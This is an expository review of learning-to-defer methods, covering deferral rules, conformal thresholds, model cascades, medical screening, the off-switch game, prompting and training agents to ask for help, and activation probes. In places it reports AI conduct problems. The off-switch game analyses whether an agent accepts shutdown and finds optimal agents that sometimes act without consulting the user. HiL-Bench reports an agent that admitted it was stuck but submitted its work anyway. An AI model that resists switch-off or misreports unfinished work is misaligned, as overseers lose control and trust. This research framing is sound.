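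Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) derive a similar rule differently in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. They imagine reweighting the data to favour the cases a model does well on, without moving too far from the original data. In one version, each case gets a weight proportional to e^(−L/γ), where L is the model's expected loss on it and γ controls the strength of the reweighting. They calculate weights for the expert in the same way, and the system defers when the model's weight divided by the expert's is low enough. With γ = 1, a case where the model has a 30% chance of error and the expert 10% has a ratio of e^(−0.2), or 0.82, ignoring a constant factor that is the same for every case. If both have a 10% chance of error, the ratio is 1. The ratio depends only on the difference in expected loss, so this version gives the same decisions as the optimal rule.

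The practical benefit is a new way to train the score. Soen and colleagues derive their training losses from a second version, which is easier to compute because it averages the exponential over the possible labels. In their experiments, the resulting method was competitive with other post-hoc methods and held up better across different kinds of corrupted data. It also kept its performance when they changed the deferral rate without retraining.

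### What staged training gives up

The argument for joint training was that a limited classifier should specialise in the cases the expert handles badly. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) measures how much a system loses under staged learning, which trains the classifier first and the rejector afterwards.

Their bound uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of functions is. It is the largest number of cases for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three points but not for four, so their VC dimension is 3. Let d_H be the VC dimension of the classifiers and d_R that of the rejectors. Charusaie and colleagues take the data and the expert that are worst for staged learning, and the pair of families with these dimensions that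 suffers least. The gap in error between staged and joint learning then satisfies

1/(d_H + 1) ≤ gap ≤ d_R/d_H

For a classifier limited to straight lines in a plane, the lower bound is 1/4, so for some combination of data and expert, staged learning makes at least 25 more errors per 100 cases. If d_H is 1,000 and d_R is 10, the gap is between about 0.1% and 1%. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of parameters, so both bounds are close to zero for a very large predictor with a small rejector. Charusaie and colleagues conclude that a large classifier may not need information about the human during training, although the system may still need the human to reach the lowest error.

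This is good support for post-hoc rules in principle, but it doesn't give a figure for a deployed language model. The upper bound covers only the best-chosen pair of families, so a particular large network could do worse. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no labels and assumes the classifier has reached the lowest error its family allows on the task. A general-purpose language model was trained mostly on other tasks and may be far from the lowest error it could reach on a lender's loans.

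Staged training also makes better use of data. A hospital might have 100,000 X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, of which its current radiologist has read only 1,000. Basic joint training can use only those 1,000, while staged training can fit the classifier on the rest and keep the 1,000 for the rejector. Charusaie and colleagues prove a smaller upper bound on the error of staged training in this situation, provided the family of classifiers contains the best possible one. This doesn't guarantee a smaller error, but it does show where joint training is likely to run short of data.

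### Setting the threshold by conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets an operator aim for a stated success rate, such as 85%, by setting the confidence threshold from the model's record on past cases. Simply setting the threshold at 85% won't produce that rate if the model is badly calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction in KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans a robot's next action and asks a person when the instruction is ambiguous.

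For an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave", the language model writes four possible actions, and the system adds a fifth option for "none of these". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which is correct, and the probability of each answer letter becomes that option's score. Suppose the operator wants an 80% success rate and has nine past scenarios with known answers. The threshold comes from four steps:

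1. Record the score that the model gave the correct option in each scenario. Say these are 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.78, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.15.
2. Subtract each from 1 to measure how badly the model did, which gives 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85.
3. Multiply the number of scenarios plus one by the target, and round up if necessary. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so take the eighth smallest value, 0.60.
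4. Subtract it from 1 to get the threshold, 0.40. In a new scenario, keep every option that scores at least 0.40.

The robot acts if exactly one option remains and asks otherwise. If the plastic bowl scores 0.48 and the metal one 0.42, both remain, so the robot asks which to use. If the scores are 0.75 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl remains, so the robot uses it.

The guarantee depends on the new scenario being drawn independently from the same source as the other nine. Its value from step 2 is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has at least an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth smallest of the nine. In that case, the correct option stays in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the system still met its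 85% target for choosing correct plans, but it had to ask for help in 86% of the scenarios, up from 67% with PaLM 2.

The 80% chance is an average, so it could be lower for an unlucky set of past scenarios. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenarios and made the threshold slightly stricter, so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability over the choice of scenarios. Labelling them took about an hour and a half for single actions and four hours for tasks with several steps. In tasks with several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so they treated the whole sequence as one case and recorded the lowest score that any correct action received.

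In a real kitchen, KnowNo's plans were right 87% of the time, against a target of 85%. A simpler method tuned to the same planning accuracy asked for help in 81% of scenarios, compared with 67% for KnowNo. Ren and colleagues also had the language model state directly whether it was certain. In simulation, this worked well at some success levels, but the user could not choose the level.

The guarantee covers less than the kitchen result might suggest. It assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and only 76% of the kitchen tasks succeeded. The 85% target also applies to all scenarios together. If every permitted failure fell among the 33% in which the robot acted without asking, it would be wrong in 45% of those. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help, either. In a multi-step task of sorting toy food, KnowNo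 completed 74% of trials against a target of 75%, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of them.

### Deferring single steps to a larger model

KnowNo scores every candidate action, which takes a lot of computation when there are many. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal that takes less computation to decide when a small language model should pass a step of a task to a large one. At each step, the small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. The system then computes the proposal's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its wording is under the small model. If the perplexity exceeds the threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action.

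Piatrashyn and colleagues first checked whether perplexity predicted a small model's mistakes better when measured on its actions or on its reasoning. They had GPT-5.2 judge 2,411 steps by the small model, Qwen3-80B, and it marked 856 as wrong. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.68 on the action and 0.62 on the reasoning. They then set the threshold on 100 practice episodes so that the large model would take over about five steps per episode.

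The main test was ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Qwen3-80B completed 68.3% of 400 episodes alone and GPT-5.2 completed 78.3%. With perplexity-based deferral, the pair completed 80.8%, although GPT-5.2 handled about 15% of the steps. The run cost $16.25, compared with $9.22 for Qwen3-80B alone and about $45 for GPT-5.2 alone.

Much of this gain didn't depend on using perplexity to choose which steps to defer. Deferring the same average number of steps at random gave a success rate of 77.0%, so perplexity accounts for about 4 of the 12.5 points. In MiniGrid, a set of simple navigation puzzles, random deferral raised the small model's success rate from 85.5% to 93.0%, and perplexity raised it to 95.0%. GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0%. Comparing ReDAct only with the small model would therefore have overstated the benefit of the perplexity rule.

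The large model in ALFWorld also often took over late, after mistakes had accumulated, because the small model became more uncertain as a failing episode went on. The threshold was set using episodes in which the small model worked alone, but deferral changes the steps that follow. Piatrashyn and colleagues found that this mismatch caused a small error in the number of deferrals, and they suggest recalibrating with deferral switched on.

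### Cascades that end with a person

Zellinger and Thomson use an even simpler signal, the number of tokens in a reasoning model's output. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they tend to write more on questions they get wrong. To defer 10% of questions, the operator sets the threshold at the length that 10% of past outputs exceed. The operator doesn't need token probabilities or access to the model's internals.

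On 500 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, deferring the 7.5% with the longest reasoning cut Qwen3-235B's error rate on the rest from about 3% to 1%. DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose from 94% to 97% when it deferred 20%. The Qwen result rests on only 14 wrong answers, an error rate of 2.8% on 500 problems. OpenAI's o3 didn't improve. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI had optimised the model's reasoning in a way that weakened the link between length and error. If so, a developer's update could stop a deferral rule from working even if the operator changed nothing.

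The full "Fail Fast, or Ask" system puts a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of the reasoning model. Llama estimates the probability that its own answer is correct. The system returns the answer if this estimate is above an upper threshold, sends the question straight to a person if it is below a lower one, and otherwise passes the question to the reasoning model. When Llama handled 60% of the questions, the system with DeepSeek R1 as its reasoning model was 37% faster and 46% cheaper, but its average accuracy across deferral rates fell from 96% to 91%. The time saved was less than expected because the questions that still reached the reasoning model were harder and took it longer. These figures were also calculated as if the person answered instantly and was always right, so they leave out the person's response time, which is the slowest part of a real system.

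Other cascades learn more of the routing. In *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) use one policy to decide whether a larger model should redo the small model's answer and another to decide whether a person should take over. The system keeps learning from the person's feedback, and it beat single models in most cases on general and medical questions. In *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs*, Montreuil, Heng and colleagues (2026) use learning to defer to allocate questions among a pool of models, which find the passage of a text that answers each question. They prove that their training loss leads to the best allocation, and report a better balance of accuracy and cost than earlier routing methods on three datasets.

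### CoDoC and medical screening

Some of the most extensive tests of a post-hoc rule come from medicine, where Dvijotham and colleagues built CoDoC to work with any diagnostic model that outputs a confidence score. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* describes an earlier mammography system that referred the less confident cases to a radiologist. CoDoC instead estimates, for each confidence score, whether the model or the clinicians are more likely to be right. It learns this from past cases with a score, a clinical opinion and a confirmed diagnosis. A screening set may contain very few cancers, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. The operator sets how much a missed cancer counts relative to a false alarm.

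Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two radiologists normally read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC either accepted the model's diagnosis or sent the scan to the radiologists. It reduced the number of women recalled for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000 while finding as many cancers, and cut the average number of readings per scan from 2.1 to 0.7. With a different setting, it found 71.0% of cancers instead of 67.6%, but the share of healthy women it correctly cleared fell from 96.1% to 95.1%, or about 10 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The researchers counted this as no worse because they had allowed a margin of 5 points.

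CoDoC also shows why it is useful to refit the rule separately. The model was less accurate at a US screening centre whose patients had not been in its training data. Dvijotham and colleagues kept the model frozen and refitted the rule on 8,783 local cases, 139 of them cancers. The combined system then correctly cleared a share of healthy women 3.2 percentage points higher than a single radiologist did, without finding fewer cancers, and needed 55% fewer readings.

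In tests for tuberculosis on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial systems but didn't improve the two most accurate. To find out why, the researchers fitted a very flexible version of the rule directly to the test data, which gave it an unfair advantage. Even this barely improved the two systems, so no rule based on their confidence scores could have helped much. An operator can run the same check on logged cases before paying for reviewers.

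All of these tests used past cases, and Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical settings hypothetical when it announced the work. Recorded readings can't show how radiologists would behave if they received only the cases that were difficult for the model.

CoDoC also doesn't show clinicians the model's opinion when it defers. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) add that option in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*. Their rule can let the model decide, defer to a person, or defer and show the person the model's advice. They describe their study as the first of learning to defer on real medical images with human annotations, although CoDoC had already used radiologists' recorded readings. The three-way rule outperformed ordinary two-stage deferral, the model alone, people alone, and people who always saw the model's advice.

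## The case for letting the acting model judge when to escalate

A post-hoc rule runs at points that a designer chose in advance, such as after each answer or before each action, but in a long task the need for help can arise at any point. For example, an agent asked to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database may not discover that "quick" is undefined until it has searched the tables and the documentation. Supporters of self-judged deferral argue that the acting model is best placed to notice such a gap because it can see the whole task.

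*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks built around gaps of this kind. Annotators removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each task, and the agent could ask a simulated person about them. On the database tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written request. A rule that sees only the input would be limited in the same way, but one that scores every step would not, so the result supports deciding during the task more clearly than leaving the decision to the model.

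The acting model also has access to its own plan. An agent that intends to replace a database table may start with steps that look harmless, such as copying data and changing settings. A check on single actions finds nothing wrong until the command that deletes the old table. By then the agent may have done a lot of work based on a mistaken assumption. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that help is most useful before an irreversible action, because the agent has fewer good ways to continue afterwards. In their survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about scores computed at the end of a task, which come too late if an early mistake has ruined everything after it.

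The third advantage is that the model can ask a question. A reviewer who sees a low confidence score knows that something may be wrong but still has to find out what. If the model asks "How many seconds counts as quick?", the reviewer can answer in one line and the model keeps the task.

An agent working alone still doesn't know how busy its reviewer is or what other agents need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes a procurement manager with several agents, each handling a different purchase. If a specification is missing, an agent can search earlier orders for it or ask the manager, and the better choice depends on the manager's workload and the other agents' needs.

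### The off-switch game

There is also a theoretical argument that an agent with the right objective would choose to defer without any outside rule. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose only aim is to do what a human values, but which is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action and can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

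Let U be the action's value to the human. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U under the robot's beliefs, and switching off is worth 0. A rational human who knows U allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting therefore keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0, which makes it worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

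This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose an agent proposes to merge two customer records. The merge is worth 10 if the user wants it and −10 if not, and the agent is 60% sure that the user wants it. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting for the user's answer is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the gain from waiting is 4. The table shows how this gain shrinks as the agent becomes more certain, and what happens if the user gives the wrong answer 20% of the time.

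| Agent's confidence | Acting | Waiting, user never wrong | Waiting, user wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

If the user is never wrong, an agent that is certain its action is right does equally well by waiting or acting. If the user is fallible, waiting is better in this example only when the user's error rate is below the agent's own chance of being wrong. An agent that is 90% confident therefore does better to act if the user errs more than 10% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag's rule uses the same comparison, but theirs comes from a loss that a designer imposed, while here it follows from the agent's objective.

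People don't err at a constant rate, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. The human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. At β = 5, the human gets a decision worth 10 wrong 12% of the time and a decision worth 1 wrong 45% of the time. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain becomes

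Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how strongly the human's permission responds to the action's true value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the human's competence. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. In the paper's example of a negative total, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

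Designers can't solve this problem by making the agent permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the agent becomes less useful once its uncertainty exceeds what the evidence justifies, and that its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from. The argument therefore depends on calibration, just as a confidence threshold does. An agent that overrates its own work, a bias that can also affect self-review, is less likely to ask.

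The game also assigns no value to the user's time. At 90% confidence, the gain of 1 disappears if answering takes time worth 2. And the game assumes that the user knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In the paper's example, an agent has code to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

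| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best agent therefore sometimes acts without consulting the user, even when the user is perfectly rational.

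A more informative question removes the problem. If the agent could tell the user which kind of code it has, the user would agree only in the two good cases, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. This supports asking detailed questions rather than giving bare warnings. But they also found cases where the best agent defers less with a limited channel than with no communication.

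*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) sets out the premises behind this line of work, the first of which is that the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences. Language models don't have that objective built in, so the theorem describes how a well-designed agent would behave, but not how to get a real model to behave that way.

### Prompts and tools for asking

The easiest method is to give the model a tool for asking questions and instructions on when to use it. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents that come with such tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. With default settings, the agents rarely used them, in some cases because the surrounding software discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had finished planning.

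The researchers then added their own asking tool and much firmer instructions, which told the agent it must ask or it would fail. Codex, running GPT-5.5, went from solving 7% of tasks within three attempts to solving 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, improved only from 3% to 15% with the best instructions they found. It responded more to a rule against inferring missing requirements from the existing code, which made little difference to Codex. An operator can therefore shift a model's threshold for asking with a prompt, but has to test each model to learn how far it will shift.

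Prompts can also separate different kinds of uncertainty. An agent may know how to order a jacket but not which colour the customer wants. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the agent to report its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in the next action. One of its tests removes words such as "black" or "leather" from half of a set of shopping requests to see whether the agent asks about those requests but not the complete ones.

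*CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents relying on a prompt alone often fail to ask necessary questions. Its method looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves. With the same limit of five questions, it chose better questions than the prompting methods on all four agents tested, including one built on GPT-5.5.

### Training a model to defer

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. In one method, R-Tuning, developers test a model on questions with known answers, then train it to answer the kinds of questions it got right and express uncertainty on the kinds it got wrong. Other methods include the costs of errors and reviews in the training examples. In reinforcement learning, the model tries whole tasks and receives rewards for better attempts. With some rewards, the model does best by stating its confidence honestly.

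Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) combine the two methods in *DoC*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow a conversation at a medical emergency and suggest a diagnosis. After every two utterances, the model outputs either a diagnosis or "defer". Deferring here means waiting for more evidence while the clinicians carry on. The model doesn't hand the decision to anyone, but the same steps could train a model to hand decisions over.

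Their training data gave the final diagnosis for each conversation but not the moment when the evidence became sufficient. They estimated that moment in four steps:

1. Mark the opening of the conversation, such as the dispatch call and the main complaint, as too early for a diagnosis.
2. Train a model on complete conversations and sample eight diagnoses from it at every point.
3. Find the earliest point after the opening from which at least six of the eight are right all the way to the end. This is the boundary.
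4. Retrain the model on everything from the boundary onwards and repeat, as long as the boundary keeps moving earlier and accuracy on held-out conversations doesn't fall.

Over three repeats, the average boundary moved from 27% to 22.5% of the way through the held-out conversations. Ge and colleagues then fine-tuned a model to output "defer" before the boundary and the correct diagnosis after it.

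In the reinforcement learning stage, the model produced eight complete runs for each conversation, and training made the choices in the higher-scoring runs more likely. The score has three parts:

| Part of the score | Right first diagnosis | Wrong first diagnosis | No diagnosis at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +1 | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| Timing, after the opening | from 0 down to −1 at the boundary and −2 at the end | 0 | −2 |
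| Stability | +1 if every later output is right | −1 if every later output is wrong | 0 |

A diagnosis during the opening has a timing score of −1 whether it is right or wrong.

These rewards imply a threshold that nobody stated. On accuracy alone, a diagnosis with probability p of being right scores p − 4.5 × (1 − p) on average, which beats the −1.5 for silence when p is above about 55%. The other two parts of the reward lower this threshold. At the last step of a conversation, a right diagnosis totals 0, a wrong one −5.5 and silence −3.5, so the model scores best by giving a diagnosis whenever p is above about 36%. Someone would have to change the rewards and retrain the model to move the threshold.

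On 60 transcribed simulations of emergencies, the model's first diagnosis was right 76.7% of the time and came on average 22% of the way through. With fine-tuning alone, the first diagnosis was right 74.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning helped more after the first diagnosis, cutting the share of wrong outputs from 22.5% to 16.4%. It could not replace fine-tuning, since a model trained by reinforcement learning alone got only 41.7% of first diagnoses right.

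Ge and colleagues also tested separate rules on the same base model. One system gave a diagnosis once its confidence passed 50%. It was right on 75.6% of complete conversations but on only 53.9% of its first diagnoses, so its main fault was answering too soon. Another system used a separately trained model to decide when to stop waiting, and it got 61.1% of first diagnoses right. A stricter confidence threshold might have narrowed the gap. The test was also small. A single clinician reviewed the 60 runs and rated 35 as helpful and 20 as harmful.

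In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B to ask a person questions. The model gained 0.3 for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, so a question was worth asking if it had more than a 25% chance of being relevant. A final reward for the share of gaps found encouraged asking even more. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more of the held-out tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so the model seems to have learned something more general than a list of typical database gaps.

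### Whether judgment improves with newer models

Self-judged deferral could improve with each new model, whereas a separate rule stays the same until someone refits it. Models were still poor at asking for help in early 2026, when Trinh and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 solved 86% of database tasks if it had all the information but 17% if it had to ask for the missing parts. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 91% to 39%. No model solved more than 10% of the programming tasks when it had to ask. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

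Newer models do much better. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, as of December 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 9.7 and GPT-6 Astra 65.3, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3. GPT-5.4 could already solve most of these tasks when given full information, so better coding can explain only part of the rise. However, two thirds of the tasks are public, so developers may have trained their models on similar ones. Progress was also uneven, with Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 35.3, slightly below Opus 4.6, so operators can't assume that upgrading a model improves its judgment about when to ask.

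### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Cosmic AI's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

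Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for both kinds of stop. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical background | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had stalled or was doing too much | 17% |
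| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 11% of Claude's stops were requests for approval, which an outside check on actions could also produce. Almost half offered a choice of approaches or asked about a vague request, which requires understanding the task. But nearly a third of interruptions were to supply context or corrections, and in some of those cases Claude presumably should have asked first.

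Anthropic warns against reading too much into the rise in stops with complexity. Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent drafts a plan before it starts work, may affect the numbers. The study counted stops without checking whether each one was needed, so it can't provide a rate of missed or unnecessary questions, as HiL-Bench does.

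An agent's own decisions to pause and ask matter more as people stop checking each step. New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. These experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they are still paying attention. Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks and recommends that other developers do the same, but says a model's ability to recognise and act on its own uncertainty "complements external safeguards like permission systems and human oversight". For example, the model can ask about a missing requirement that no permission setting covers, and a permission system can stop a deletion that the model wrongly judged to be safe.

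## The case for reading the deferral signal from internal activations

A model's stated confidence can miss information that the model has already computed. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of predicting whether language models had answered trivia questions correctly. One was to ask the model to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100, and another was to train a small classifier on the model's activations at the first token of the answer. For Llama 2 13B, predictions from stated confidence were right 60% of the time, barely better than always guessing the more common outcome, while those from a classifier on the raw activations were right 68% of the time. But for Llama 3 8B, stated confidence was slightly more accurate than the same kind of classifier, at 79% compared with 76%.

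A probe for deferral is a classifier that reads the acting model's internal activations to decide when the system should defer. The evidence comes from inside the model, but the probe and its decision threshold stay outside it. Supporters say this keeps the threshold adjustable while using evidence that may never appear in the model's output. A simple probe also adds very little computation, because the model computes its activations anyway and the probe only has to multiply them by weights and add the results.

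### Building a probe

Building a probe takes five steps:

1. Run the model on questions with known answers and save what it answers.
2. Label each answer right or wrong. Unit tests can do this for code, but other answers may need a person or another model to grade them.
3. Record the activations at one layer and one token. This gives a list of numbers for each answer, often several thousand long.
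4. Fit a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number and a constant, so that right answers get high scores and wrong ones low scores. A penalty on large weights makes it harder for the probe to memorise its examples.
5. On separate cases, correct the scores so that they match observed frequencies, and choose the threshold.

Suppose a layer has only three activations, and on one loan application they are 1.5, −0.4 and 0.2. The fitted weights are 0.8, −1.0 and 2.0, and the constant is −0.6. The weighted sum is 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.0, and adding the constant gives 1.4. The logistic function turns this into a score of 1/(1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 80%. But the model was right on only 70% of past cases with scores near 80%, so the corrected score is 70%.

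If a review costs $50 and an error costs $200, the threshold is 75% and the loan goes to the reviewer. If the cost of a review rises to $80, the threshold falls to 60% and the model decides the loan itself, without any change to the probe's weights.

A probe's score can also reflect something much simpler than the model's grasp of the problem, such as the length of the prompt. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a probe that predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests before the model has written any of it, with an AUROC of 0.88. Predicting from prompt length alone gives 0.66. An operator should therefore compare any probe with simple signals like this before arranging access to activations.

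### Before or after the answer

Deferring before the model answers saves the time that a bad answer would have taken. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes on the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, often with fewer than 1,000 labelled examples. They used held-out cases to set a threshold so that the probe made a prediction only when it was likely to be at least 90% accurate. In one test of whether a model would refuse a malicious request or comply, the probes made predictions on 83% of the requests, and over 90% of those predictions were right. But the probes could not predict whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong, which Ashok and May attribute to the model lacking the knowledge needed to tell.

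*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that such predictions are possible but that their accuracy depends on the task. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a probe on the last token of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.83 for one on the last token of the answer. On a set of general reasoning questions, the figures were 0.81 and 0.92. A classifier using only the question text scored 0.53 on the medical questions and 0.74 on the reasoning questions. Wording therefore shows more about the difficulty of a reasoning question than of a medical one, which may look easy but require a fact the model doesn't have.

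### HARISSA

Alkiek and colleagues designed HARISSA for organisations that keep their data on their own machines and so can't send hard questions to a large commercial model. The system can spend more of its own computing time on a question or defer it to a person. On a single device, it can answer directly or reason first. On a server, it can choose among versions of the same model with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

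The system tries these options from cheapest to most expensive. Suppose it requires a score of at least 0.6 to let an option answer and at least 0.5 to accept its answer. If the smallest model scores 0.45 before answering, the system skips it. The next model scores 0.70 and answers, but its answer scores 0.40, so the system discards the answer and tries the next larger model. If the largest model's answer also scores below 0.5, the question goes to a person.

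The main comparisons were with two other cascades. FrugalGPT uses a separate small language model to grade each answer. Self-REF trains the acting model to output a confidence token after its answer, so the signal is the model's own judgment even though the threshold is outside. On the device, with deferral to a person switched off, the results on MedQA were:

| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
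|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 78.8% | 9.8 |
| Always reason first | 86.2% | 81.0 |
| FrugalGPT | 85.6% | 70.6 |
| Self-REF | 84.5% | 45.0 |
| HARISSA | 85.7% | 33.0 |

Across three sets of questions, HARISSA was on average 0.8 points less accurate than always reasoning first, but 2.7 times faster. Alkiek and colleagues found in tuning that the best threshold for skipping an answer in advance was zero, so the device never skipped one and every deferral depended on the probe on the finished answer. Skipping was more useful on the server, where HARISSA answered 81.8% of the MedQA questions correctly, compared with about 70% for the other two cascades at nearly the same speed.

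With deferral on, the device sent 8.7% of the MedQA questions to a person, and the share of questions with a wrong answer fell from 14.3% to 9.7%. This 32% reduction in errors was nearly four times the reduction from deferring the same number of questions at random. On the reasoning questions, deferring the 10% with the lowest probe scores left 4.9% with wrong answers, compared with 7.9% when the questions were selected by Self-REF's confidence token.

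These tests included no separate penalty for using the person's time. Alkiek and colleagues reused the threshold for accepting an answer, which they had tuned for speed and accuracy. On the server, this threshold led to no deferrals on the MedQA questions, although 18% of the answers were wrong.

HARISSA fine-tunes the model to make its activations more informative about correctness, so it isn't a purely external addition. The fine-tuning barely changed the model's answers, but when Alkiek and colleagues skipped it and only fitted new probes, accuracy on MedQA fell to 83.2%, slightly below Self-REF, which also fine-tunes its model.

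### Handing off a spoken question

A voice assistant has to decide quickly whether to defer, because a long pause sounds unnatural and a wrong answer is awkward to take back. In *Local or Escalate?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) added a probe to MiniCPM-o 4.5, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time, without retraining the model. The probe estimates the risk of a wrong answer at the moment the model switches from listening to speaking. If the risk is too high, the assistant says it needs a moment to check, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answers the question using web search.

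The researchers fitted the probe on 5,228 examples and set three thresholds by budget, which would have escalated 15%, 30% or 50% of the past questions. On 240 test questions, the results were:

| Policy | Accuracy | Average wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Speech model alone | 42.1% | 1.1 s |
| Probe, 15% budget | 48.8% | 2.2 s |
| Probe, 30% budget | 60.0% | 4.7 s |
| Probe, 50% budget | 69.2% | 6.0 s |
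| Always escalate | 79.6% | 8.7 s |

Escalating half the questions at random would have given 60.8% accuracy, so the probe accounts for about 8 of the 27 points gained at the largest budget. On four outside sets of spoken questions, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 83.2%, compared with 76.0% for random escalation. The same threshold escalated from 21% of questions on the easiest set to 63% on the hardest, so an operator who sets a threshold to fit a budget can exceed that budget when the questions change.

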